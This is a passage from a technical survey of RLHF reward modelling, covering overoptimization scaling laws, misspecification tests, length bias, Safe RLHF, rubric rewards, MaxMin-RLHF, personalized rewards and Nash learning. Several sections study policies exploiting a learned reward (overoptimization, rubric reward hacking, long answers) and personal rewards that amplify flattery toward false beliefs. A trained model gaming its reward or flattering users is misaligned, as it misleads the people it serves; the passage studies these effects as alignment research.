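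One remedy for overfitting changes the labels during training. After each pass, the new label is 30% the old label and 70% the reward model's prediction. If the label was 1 and the model predicts 0.6, the next pass uses 0.72. When a pair is rarely compared, its label drifts toward one half before the reward has moved much, so a single odd result does little harm. With this method, the held-out loss kept falling and the policy's quality, as scored by the 6-billion-parameter model, kept rising.

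Stopping the standard fit early helps for a related reason. Zhu and colleagues prove that after one training step from equal scores, an option's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, this difference is about +462 for A, −462 for B, and either +1 or −1 for C. A therefore ranks first regardless of which option won the rare comparison. But C scores far above B, although the two are equally worthless, so early stopping replaces a catastrophic error with a milder one.

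All the labels in the language-model experiment came from one scoring function and followed the Bradley-Terry model, so the experiment couldn't reveal harm from disagreement among raters or from their systematic mistakes. Zhu and colleagues attribute both overfitting and overoptimization to the variance of preference data, but allow that bias may also contribute.

### Overoptimization with a single judge

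*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements of overoptimization. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold reward model. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labeled the one it scored higher as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

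The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The gold score, measured from its starting level, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

with different constants $a$ and $b$ for the two methods. Under these formulas, best-of-$N$ loses its entire gain at twice the distance of the peak, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning loses it at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. The best-of-$N$ formula passed a genuine test. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then held up to $N = 60{,}000$.

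Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score and delayed its decline. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. Going through the same data four times instead of once left the gold score unchanged, but one pass through four times as much data raised it substantially. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

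Independent noise in the reward can't easily explain the decline, since true quality would normally keep rising under that kind of error. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy moves to answers unlike the training examples. They can't say how much of this problem would have disappeared with unlimited comparisons.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses the same design and makes the gold model much larger than the reward model to simulate human preferences that are too complex for a finite network. The design therefore includes one form of misspecification, a network too small for its task. But the gold model is itself a single reward model, so the design leaves out disagreement between people, context that the reward model lacks, and any gap between what raters choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues name that gap as the main limitation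 of their work. Their curves show that overoptimization can happen even when everyone agrees, but they don't measure how much worse disagreement makes it.

### More comparisons, and fresher ones

Recent studies have measured what additional data can do, again with a single judge. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement in true reward that $M$ comparisons can support:

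$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among answers, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed in policy training, and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Intuitively, $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, and no method can identify which of the others are good. The best of $2M$ random draws from a bell curve is only about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average.

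This limit rises slowly. If every answer were relevant and the policy could move freely, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would raise it to 6.2. To test the predicted shape, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter judge, varying the number of comparisons, $M$, over the same range. The peak reward closely followed a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$, although for the smallest model a curve in $\log M$ fitted almost equally well. The pattern persisted for the two smaller models when the researchers randomly reversed a third of the labels. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

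Given this result, a developer can't diagnose misspecification just because doubling a dataset barely improves the trained model. The reward function may already fit the labels as well as its form allows, but the gains here were also small when one consistent judge supplied every label.

Developers can also collect comparisons of the trained model's own answers, refit the reward, and train again. Gao and colleagues predicted from their formula that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds would add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. They assumed that the constants stay the same in every round and that the total distance is the sum of the distances covered in each round.

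Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small language models, using a 7-billion-parameter judge to label new answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. After one round, heavy optimization pushed the gold score below zero. After four, the gold score stayed positive and was much closer to the learned score. Keeping all earlier comparisons worked best, as did restarting the policy from its original version each round, because an overoptimized policy was hard to repair. The gains faded after three rounds. Some overoptimization remained after four, which a small network, too few comparisons, or both could explain.

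Ackermann and colleagues tried to get a similar benefit without new labels by giving more weight to comparisons of answers that the trained policy had become more likely to generate. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, their full method won 73.6% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 62.9% for standard training. A larger reward model again judged the comparisons. Reweighting adds no information and usually makes estimates noisier, so an improvement from it would suggest misspecification.

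But the evidence that reweighting caused the improvement is weak. To limit noise, the researchers raised each weight to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times more likely counted at most 1.4% more. They also changed the KL penalty to measure divergence from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate set of experiments with one run each, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% after two stages of training and 71.7% after three.

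### Tests for telling the errors apart

The table gives the expected result of each test when one kind of error dominates.

| Test | Estimation error | Shortcut learning | Misspecification |
|---|---|---|---|
| More comparisons from the same source | The error shrinks | The error stays | The error stays, and may grow if the two parts had been canceling |
| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Lower than on the training data | Good, because the shortcut works there too | Can be as high as any reward could reach |
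| Stopping the reward model's training early | Often helps | Helps only if the model learns the shortcut late | The best fit is still wrong |
| Fresh labels on the trained model's outputs | The error shrinks for the answers the policy now writes | People can reject answers that exploit the shortcut | Raters repeat the same biases and disagreements |
| New information about the rater or situation | Doesn't help, and gives the model more to learn | Rarely helps | Helps if this information was what the reward lacked |
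| A change in which pairs people compare | Changes how precise the fit is | Can separate the shortcut from real quality | Moves the best fit itself, even with unlimited data |

Stopping policy training early is less informative than stopping the reward model's training early, because it limits the damage from any error in the reward. An improvement from fresh labels is also ambiguous, since the labels may have filled a gap in the data, exposed a shortcut, or moved a misspecified fit closer to the truth for the answers the policy now produces. The effect of changing the pairs is easier to interpret if the dataset is large. In the earlier example of three groups with cyclic preferences, leaving out one pair moved an answer from first place to last, which couldn't happen with a correctly specified reward and unlimited data.

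Developers rely most on held-out accuracy, which is nearly useless for detecting misspecification. It can detect overfitting because chance patterns in one sample don't recur in another, but raters' biases do, since the same people label the held-out pairs under the same conditions. In the example of the rater swayed by confidence, a reward that scores the wrong answer higher predicts 73% of her held-out choices, and no reward can do better. A reward that matched the answers' true values would predict only 27%, so a developer who chose between the two by held-out accuracy would choose the wrong one.

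Moderate accuracy is also hard to interpret. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reports that reward models often reach at most 60–75% accuracy on held-out comparisons, and describes finding the true upper limit for different kinds of preference data as an essential step in studying these models. The rate at which raters agree doesn't determine this limit. In two cases described earlier, raters agree 70% of the time. If everyone shares one ranking and makes random mistakes, a perfect reward model would match 82% of the labels. If raters never make mistakes but split evenly on 60% of the comparisons, no reward model could exceed 70%. A reward model that scores 70% could therefore still improve substantially in the first case but not at all in the second.

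A held-out set would be more useful if its labels came from a better source than the training labels, such as experts with plenty of time, users who have tried the advice, or the independent correctness checks that Wen and colleagues used.

### Sorting the causes of long answers

Overfitting in the narrow sense probably explains little of the drift toward long answers. Sampling noise should favor short answers about as often as long ones, but the reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained on three helpfulness datasets all favored long ones. The datasets were also large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

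Shortcut learning explains part of reward models' bias toward longer answers. After the preference data was balanced for length, the Stack policy wrote shorter answers that simulated judges preferred, while the RLCD reward model still favored length. Neither result would be expected if the reward model had simply learned a real preference for length.

Gao and colleagues describe two ways in which such a shortcut can arise. Longer answers may be better across the lengths in the training data but stop being better at some greater length. Fresh labels on the trained model's very long answers would correct that. Alternatively, informative answers may tend to be long, so length correlates with quality without causing it. Correcting this requires pairs that differ in length but not in information. In other experiments, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would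 have preferred short ones, but they gave no measurements.

The conflict between the two readers asking about a wine stain is misspecification, because more comparisons only make the estimate of the majority's preference more precise. The gap between users and raters who find reading less of a burden is also misspecification, because all of those raters' labels, including the held-out ones, reflect that lighter burden. The experiments by Singhal and colleagues don't measure how much either one lengthens real answers.

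Removing every shortcut from the learned reward might not stop the drift toward long answers. Suppose the reward is 0.9 higher for the long answer, with 0.5 coming from a shortcut and 0.4 from the 60% of readers who want more detail. Better-chosen comparison pairs would remove the 0.5, but the remaining 0.4 is enough to make nearly every answer long at a KL weight of 0.05.

The WebGPT results can't be sorted this way, because the recorded choices fit two explanations. After the researchers balanced the lengths of the answers, the reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance. Raters may have been making a systematic mistake by choosing longer answers because they look thorough, or they may have preferred the fuller content that comes with length, in which case balancing discarded a real preference.

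Researchers could distinguish these explanations by writing four answers to each question: a short and a long version with only the basic information, and a short and a long version with more. Raters would first say what they need the answer for. If they preferred the longer of two versions with the same information, whatever their need, they would be rewarding length itself. If their preference depended on the stated need, the reward would be missing context. A reward model trained on ordinary comparisons could then score the same four answers. If it favored length more than the raters did, the excess would be a shortcut the model had learned.

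### Would a richer input make this an ordinary data problem?

Someone could object that misspecification depends entirely on what the reward model receives as input. If developers add the reader's identity and purpose to the input and use a large enough network, the model will be able to represent a correct reward, and every remaining error will be estimation error. More data would then solve the problem, so calling it fundamental, as Casper and colleagues do, would be misleading.

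Giving a reward model the context it lacks can largely fix the misspecification caused by that gap. If the model's input showed that a particular reader needed a quick answer, the model could score the short answer higher for that person. But each comparison would then provide less information about everyone else. Ten yes-or-no facts about a reader define 1,024 kinds of reader, so 100,000 comparisons give an average of about 98 for each kind. Even if all 98 concerned the same choice between a short and a long answer, an estimate of a 60% preference would be off by five percentage points or more about a third of the time. Developers can share data between similar readers, but they then have to assume how readers resemble each other, and if that assumption is wrong, the reward is misspecified again.

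Giving the reward model more inputs doesn't help when people's choices misrepresent what they value. If confident prose sways a rater, adding her identity to the data helps the model predict that she will be swayed, but it doesn't separate her bias from what she values. That takes a different kind of evidence, such as an independent check of whether the answer was correct. And if a person has no ranking of two options, more information about her won't supply one.

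The information must also be available when the chatbot is used. A rater can fill in a form about her purpose, but a user may type only one line, leaving the policy without that information. When one answer must serve everybody, as on a company's help page about carpet stains, someone still has to decide how much weight each reader gets.

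## Using more than one reward

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to fitting one reward to pooled comparisons. Some keep separate scores for different aims or people. Others produce a single score but estimate it differently, and one method uses no reward. Each addresses a particular source of misspecification, but still requires someone to make a decision that the data can't settle.

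### Separate scores for separate aims

A rater who must pick the better of two answers has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and the label doesn't record how. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had raters judge helpfulness and harm separately. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, raters can call a detailed reply more helpful and a refusal less harmful. The raters also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and counted it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

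The researchers fitted a reward model $R$ to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ to the harm judgements. Rankings alone would leave the zero point of the cost arbitrary, so they used the safety labels to set it. Training pushes $C$ above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones. The researchers then looked for the most helpful policy whose answers are all safe:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x,y) \le 0 \;\text{ for every prompt and answer.}$$

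Separate scores remove one piece of hidden context, namely which aim the rater had in mind. Developers could also add the two scores with fixed weights, but a limit can select a compromise that no fixed weights would. Suppose someone locked out of a house asks how to pick the lock, and the model has three possible answers:

| Answer | Helpfulness $R$ | Cost $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 10 | 5 |
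| Advice on finding a locksmith | 3 | −1 |
| Refusal | 0 | −5 |

With the weighted sum $R - \lambda C$, the instructions score higher than the advice whenever $\lambda$ is below 1.17, and the refusal scores higher than the advice whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.75. These ranges cover every value of $\lambda$, so no weight puts the advice first. With the limit, the advice comes first because the instructions are excluded and the advice is more helpful than the refusal.

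Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0,$$

where developers can raise $d$ to make the limit stricter. This change brings the original problem back. With $d = 0$ and no KL penalty, the best policy in the example gives the instructions half the time and refuses the other half. Its average cost is 0 and its average helpfulness is 5, compared with 3 for always giving the advice, but half of its answers are unsafe. The weighted sum has in fact returned, because training enforces the average limit by subtracting $\lambda C$ from the reward. It raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is too high and lowers it otherwise.

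Dai and colleagues trained a small model, Alpaca-7B, in three rounds, and human evaluators found that it became both more helpful and less harmful. The researchers also report a better balance between the two aims than with fixed weights. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the method does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets the limit, and adds a probabilistic guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average and could therefore rule out the half-and-half policy. With any of these methods, developers must still choose the categories of harm and the strictness of the limit, and the limit will not prevent harms that the cost model fails to detect.

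### Written criteria

Developers can also write down what a good answer should contain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a rubric, which is a checklist for a particular prompt. A language model judges each answer against the checklist, and the policy trains on the resulting score. The method is meant for real-world questions that an automatic checker can't mark. It makes the standard explicit, whereas raters making ordinary comparisons may each apply a different one.

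The rubric has several criteria, but the policy still trains on one number. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for combining them. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, positive for a desired property and negative for an undesired one, and the judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if the answer has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

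For example, a rubric for a question about a child's fever might give 5 points for saying when to see a doctor, 2 for being brief, and −3 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. A brief answer that says when to see a doctor but recommends aspirin scores 4. A brief answer that does neither scores 2, so training favors the dangerous answer. Changing the aspirin weight to −10 reverses the order, with scores of −3 and 2. As with any weighted sum, somebody has to decide how much of one good makes up for a given harm.

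*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) marks each criterion as essential or additional and gives it a weight. A program checks criteria against a known target where possible, and a language model judges the rest. Several leading language models propose the criteria independently, and a second step merges their proposals. This saves human labor but leaves much of the choice of criteria to models that may share a bias, such as a preference for long answers.

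The judging can go wrong too. *Judging the Judges* (2026) notes that research has focused almost entirely on better rubrics, and it uses the verdicts of several judges instead of one as the training signal. But if the judges interpret a criterion such as "shows empathy" differently, combining their verdicts into a single score can hide that disagreement.

Some developers also publish principles that apply to all prompts, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Principles this general need more interpretation than a checklist, but developers can state which ones take priority in a conflict, and outsiders can then dispute that decision. A reward fitted to pooled comparisons also resolves these conflicts, but no one has written down how.

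### Predicting a spread of scores

Keeping aims separate requires knowing which aim each label reflects. When nobody recorded this, developers can use distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues designed to detect hidden context. Instead of one score, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer. The winner $y_w$ beats the loser $y_l$ with probability

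$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_w - \mu_l}{\sqrt{s_w^2 + s_l^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. A large $s$ means that the answer's value depends heavily on something the model can't see. If an answer wins about as often against very good answers as against very bad ones, for instance, a large $s$ fits its record better than any single score. The spread doesn't represent a shortage of data, so it remains even with unlimited comparisons.

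The statistic $r^2$ summarizes the result for a whole dataset. It is the variance of the predicted means divided by the sum of that variance and the average of $s^2$, so it falls as hidden context matters more. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and found an $r^2$ of 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, and only 0.53 for the mixture, although the model received no indication that the mixture contained two aims.

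A single $r^2$ is harder to interpret. A second version of the method, which predicts a probability for each of several fixed scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three datasets. So 0.53 was the result for mixed aims in one version and for harmlessness labels alone in the other. Careless raters and real conflicts of values can both lower $r^2$, so developers still have to read the disputed answers to find the cause.

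The spread can also make training more cautious. Developers can rank answers by a low quantile, such as the value that an answer's score exceeds 99% of the time. An answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 has a 1% quantile of about −2.7. An answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has one of about −0.2, so it ranks higher despite its lower mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues repeated their jailbreak test with this rule:

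| Reward model trained on the mixed data | Harmful answer ranked higher | Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, ranked by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

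The best version cut the number of failures from 47 pairs to 25 but lost two percentage points of accuracy. The improvement came from ranking cautiously, since both versions did worse than the standard model when they ranked responses by mean score. Caution works well for jailbreaks because the disputed answer is usually the harmful one. On a political question, the same rule could favor bland answers, because a small group of strongly opposed raters could almost veto an answer.

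The method does not recover average utility either. In the model above, the answer that wins more than half of the comparisons must have the higher mean, so the college chatbot's answer that omits the Pell Grant information would still rank first by mean. At best, developers could tell from the spread that users disagree, and would then have to decide how cautious to be.

### Protecting the worst-off group

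Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward to each group of raters, without knowing the groups in advance. Their algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each model to its own raters, and repeats. This removes the assumption that everyone shares a scale of values, but it requires several labels from each person. The policy then maximizes the average reward of whichever group is worst off:

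$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $r_u$ is the reward of group $u$.

To motivate the method, Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower limit on how far a policy trained on one pooled reward falls short of a policy trained for a single group. The shortfall is larger for smaller groups and for groups with more unusual preferences. They call this an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. But when groups want incompatible answers, every shared policy, including the max-min policy, falls short of policies tailored to each group. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the worst-off group should take priority.

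Their experiment with movie reviews is better evidence for the method. Most of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and barely cared about length, while a minority wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. A short positive review would have pleased both groups, but the model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews and did not keep them short. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones with the language models GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B.

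When interests do conflict, the result depends on how developers compare the groups' scores. In the college example, the richer students gain 1 when the chatbot omits the grant information, and the poorer ones gain 10 when it includes it. If the chatbot includes it with probability $q$, the richer students get $1-q$ on average and the poorer ones get $10q$. Ignoring the KL penalty, the max-min policy makes these equal, so the chatbot mentions the grant only 9% of the time and each group gets 0.91. Always mentioning it would give an average of 2.0.

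Adding 5 to every score for the richer students doesn't change their predicted choices, but the max-min policy now mentions the grant 55% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only affine combinations of the groups' rewards (weighted sums plus a constant) give the same ordering for every set of rewards that fits the data. This rules out max-min and makes the plain average the natural choice.

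Developers using max-min could set the zero point by measuring each group's gain over the starting model. If that model mentions the grant half the time, any change helps one group and hurts the other, so the max-min policy keeps mentioning it half the time. The developers would then need to justify treating the starting model's behavior as a fair baseline.

Averages have a milder version of the same problem, because they need the rewards to share a unit but not a zero point. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the unit by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy, so a group that labels carelessly will seem to have weaker preferences. *MPO* (2025) shows that a max-min policy also maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards, with the weights that are least favorable to that policy.

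### A reward for each person

A reward model that receives information about the user doesn't have to merge different people's scales. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer this information from a person's earlier choices. An encoder network takes several pairs of answers that the person has judged and summarizes them as a list of numbers $z$, with a measure of uncertainty about those numbers. The reward model then scores answers using $r(x, y, z)$, and the policy can also receive $z$. Poddar and colleagues report more accurate rewards on language datasets with diverse users.

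In the wine-stain example, suppose 60% of users want long answers, 40% want short ones, and each user picks their preferred kind 80% of the time. After a new user picks one short answer, the probability that they prefer short answers rises from 40% to 73%. After three short picks, it is 98%. While the probabilities are still close to even, the system can ask the user to compare a pair of answers that would settle which kind they prefer. Poddar and colleagues propose using the model's uncertainty in this way.

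A more recent approach describes the user in words. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses a persona, a short description of the user, to guide the reward model. A user could read and correct this description more easily than a list of numbers. However, neither form reliably captures what the user needs at the moment. Someone who wants a two-line answer while standing over a stain may want two pages the next day for a cleaning manual.

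Most people also provide few labels. The encoder reduces this problem by sharing data between users, which again requires assumptions about how they resemble each other. A person with unusual tastes and a short history will get answers suited to other people, and a person with no history gets the population's default.

Personal rewards can also make flattery worse. Suppose 20% of raters hold a false belief and, 80% of the time, prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. The other raters prefer the agreeing answer only 10% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 24% of the pooled comparisons, so the pooled reward favors correcting the error. A personal reward for the believers scores agreement 1.39 higher than correction. Although pooling can deprive a minority of information it needs, as with the Pell Grant, here it protects a minority from its own mistake. Personal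 rewards could also divide people if a chatbot learned to give supporters of opposing parties different accounts of the same event.

One answer to both worries is to personalize only features such as length, tone and assumed background knowledge, and to use a shared reward for accuracy and safety. Shirali and colleagues similarly note that a single policy may be preferable where a widely accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Someone then has to decide which features to personalize, which is easy for bullet points and harder for how bluntly to describe a medical risk.

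### Estimating the average without names

A developer who wants one policy for everybody could aim for the policy with the highest average utility. Anonymous comparisons don't always contain enough information to identify that policy, so the developer must also make an assumption or measure something new.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) take the first route in *The Sign Estimator*. They show that when rewards are linear in an answer's features and the differences between compared answers follow a bell curve, the standard fit is a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, so people with stronger preferences get less weight. Someone who splits 50–50 has a variance of 0.25, while someone who picks the same answer 99% of the time has a variance of about 0.01.

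The proposed remedy, the sign estimator, changes only the loss. Standard training fits the reward to how often each answer wins. The sign estimator instead selects the reward that ranks the preferred answer higher in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of the size of the gap between the two answers' rewards. This works if individual utilities are spread symmetrically around their average, because the answer that wins more than half of the comparisons then also has the higher average utility.

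In an earlier example with three options, the majority was right about every pair, but the Borda count ranked the second-best option first. The sign estimator would rank all three correctly, because the correct ranking agrees with more comparisons than any other ranking does.

To test the method, Aouad and colleagues used 200 "digital twins", which are language-model imitations of real survey respondents. For 43,834 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, GPT-4o-mini predicted how likely each twin was to prefer one answer over the other. The researchers represented the true average preference and each estimate of it as directions in a space of answer features, and measured error as the angle between them. An angle of 0° is a perfect match, and 90° means the two are unrelated. With 200,000 comparisons, the standard method was off by about 63° and the sign estimator by 41°. The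 standard method's estimate disagreed with the true average on roughly 13% of pairs, compared with just under 8% for the sign estimator.

The researchers also sorted the twins into groups with the algorithm from *MaxMin-RLHF*. Two groups gave a better estimate of the average than one pooled reward, but three or five groups made it worse, perhaps because each group had less data. The sign estimator was more accurate than all of these, without linking any labels to individuals. The twins' preferences were not exactly symmetric, so the method tolerates some departure from the symmetry it assumes. But the twins were simulated and fairly similar, with two twins' probabilities differing by about 10 percentage points on average.

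The sign estimator fails when disagreement among users is strongly lopsided. Aouad and colleagues criticize standard training with an example in which 70% of users gain 1 from an option and 30% lose a large amount, say 10. The average effect is −2.3, but with ordinary noisy choices the option wins 51% of comparisons. The sign estimator uses only whether an option wins more than half of its comparisons, so it would also make this mistake.

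*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a measurement of how long each person takes to choose. It uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold $b$ in favor of one option. The evidence drifts toward the better option at a speed equal to the difference in utility, so people with strong preferences tend to decide quickly. Without the response times, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

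The method gives each choice a weight that depends on the time $t$ it took. For quick decisions the weight is close to $b/t - 1/b$, so with $b = 1$ a choice made at $t = 0.1$ counts three times as much as one made at $t = 0.25$. Echenique and colleagues prove that the weighted average of the choices approaches the true average preference, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. In the college example, the poorer students would choose much faster than the richer ones, so their choices would count for more.

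The researchers tested the idea on 13,793 decisions by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. With 5,000 of these decisions, the estimate was about 3.6° from the average of the participants' individual preferences, compared with about 6.5° when it was based on choices alone. Both errors are small, and the task is much simpler than comparing two essays. A long answer takes longer to read whatever the rater thinks of it, and under the simple model this extra time would look like indifference unless researchers corrected for it.

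The method also assumes that everyone has the same threshold. Someone with half the usual threshold decides four times as fast between equally good options, so impatient raters could appear to have strong preferences. If raters learned that fast clicks carried more weight, some might hurry on purpose. Standard preference datasets don't include response times, although these would be easy to record.

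Knowing which group each rater belongs to would help, but methods that skip the reward model can't make full use of it. Shirali and colleagues consider data in which every group has judged every pair. They find a training loss that leads such methods to the policy with the highest average reward, but it uses only the pairs on which all groups agree, and they prove that no loss with this guarantee can use the other pairs. If five groups each chose at random, they would agree on one pair in 16. To use the remaining data, developers have to train a reward model for each group and average the scores, which takes more resources.

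### Training on win rates alone

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the score for each answer with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how often people would choose the first. Two policies then play a game in which each gives an answer and the preferred answer wins. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. As in ordinary RLHF, a KL term keeps both policies close to the starting model.

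Because there are no scores to fit, a cycle in preferences doesn't cause a misfit. In the earlier example of three groups, 70% of raters preferred A to B, 60% preferred B to C, and 70% preferred C to A. Without the KL term, the equilibrium gives A 20% of the time, B 40% and C 40%. This mixture wins exactly half of its comparisons against any single answer. A fitted reward put either A or C first depending on which pairs people had compared, but the equilibrium doesn't depend on how often developers sample each pair, as long as they sample all of them enough.

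As mentioned earlier, this method also has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average utility. Gölz and colleagues give a short proof. Let $U$ be a policy's average utility, with each user's utilities between 0 and 1 and choice sharpness $k$. For any two policies, the curve that turns utility into choices satisfies

$$P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{k}{4}\,U(\pi_1) - \big(\sigma(k) - \tfrac12\big)\,U(\pi_2).$$

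Now let $\pi_1$ be the Nash policy and $\pi_2$ the policy with the highest average utility within the same KL limit. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any policy in that range, so the left side can't be negative. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{U(\pi_2)}{U(\pi_1)} \;\le\; \frac{k/4}{\sigma(k)-\frac12} \;=\; \frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}.$$

This is the unavoidable minimum given earlier, about 2.34 at $k = 4.6$. RLHF's worst case is higher, and with a KL limit it can grow exponentially in $k$. In the earlier example, a KL limit kept the policy from the best answer, C, and RLHF chose B over A because of how each compared with C. The Nash policy would choose A, since most users prefer it to B directly.

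A guarantee of 2.34 still allows the policy to lose more than half of the achievable utility. When there are only two answers, the method follows the majority. In the college example with noisy choices, leaving out the grant information wins 58% of comparisons. Without a KL limit, the Nash policy would always leave it out, which would give an average utility of 0.8 instead of 2.0. The method removes the assumption of a consistent scale but doesn't measure how strongly people feel. The policy may also randomly give different answers to the same question.

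The equilibrium is also difficult to find. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) trains the policy against a mixture of its current and original versions, proves that this converges in a simplified setting, and tests it on summarizing text. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that simple self-play may be unstable, proposes a more stable version, and applies it to language models. The guarantee on average utility assumes that training reaches the equilibrium and that the preference model is accurate, even for pairs of answers that nobody compared.

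### The choices that remain

Developers who use these methods still make value judgements. They no longer let one reward settle every conflict, but they must choose weights, limits, groups or a rule for combining scores. Fitting one reward to pooled data is also a choice, since it amounts to a Borda count that depends on which pairs developers happened to sample. An explicit limit on harm is easier to criticize and change than the effects of that sampling.

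Data can also settle some of these questions, such as how many groups to use. Developers can test how well the rewards from each number of groups predict rater choices held out from training. No such test can determine how much helpfulness is worth a given risk, or whether a small group with a strong need should outweigh a large one with a mild preference. Those decisions need some accepted procedure, and people outside the developer's staff could also make them.

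Voting theory raises a deeper objection. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking can always meet four modest conditions. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. The group's ranking of A and B must depend only on how individuals rank those two. No single person may dictate the result, and the group's ranking must not contain cycles. This seems to imply that no method of combining raters' preferences can be fully fair.

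Echenique and colleagues reply that Arrow's theorem applies to rankings that contain no information about strength of preference. They cite 1977 work by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showing that averaging becomes possible once people's utilities are comparable. Response times could make them comparable, but only if the same speed indicates the same strength of preference in everyone. Arrow's problem then becomes a measurement problem, which may be easier to make progress on but is far from solved for chatbot answers.

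Other methods avoid the theorem by giving up one of its conditions. Borda count lets a third option affect how the group ranks two others, and Nash learning produces a mixture of answers instead of a ranking. Personal rewards avoid the group decision when an answer concerns only the person who asked. For example, two people asking how to remove wine from a carpet can get answers of different lengths. But a limit on dangerous instructions protects people outside the conversation, so the person asking can't set it alone.
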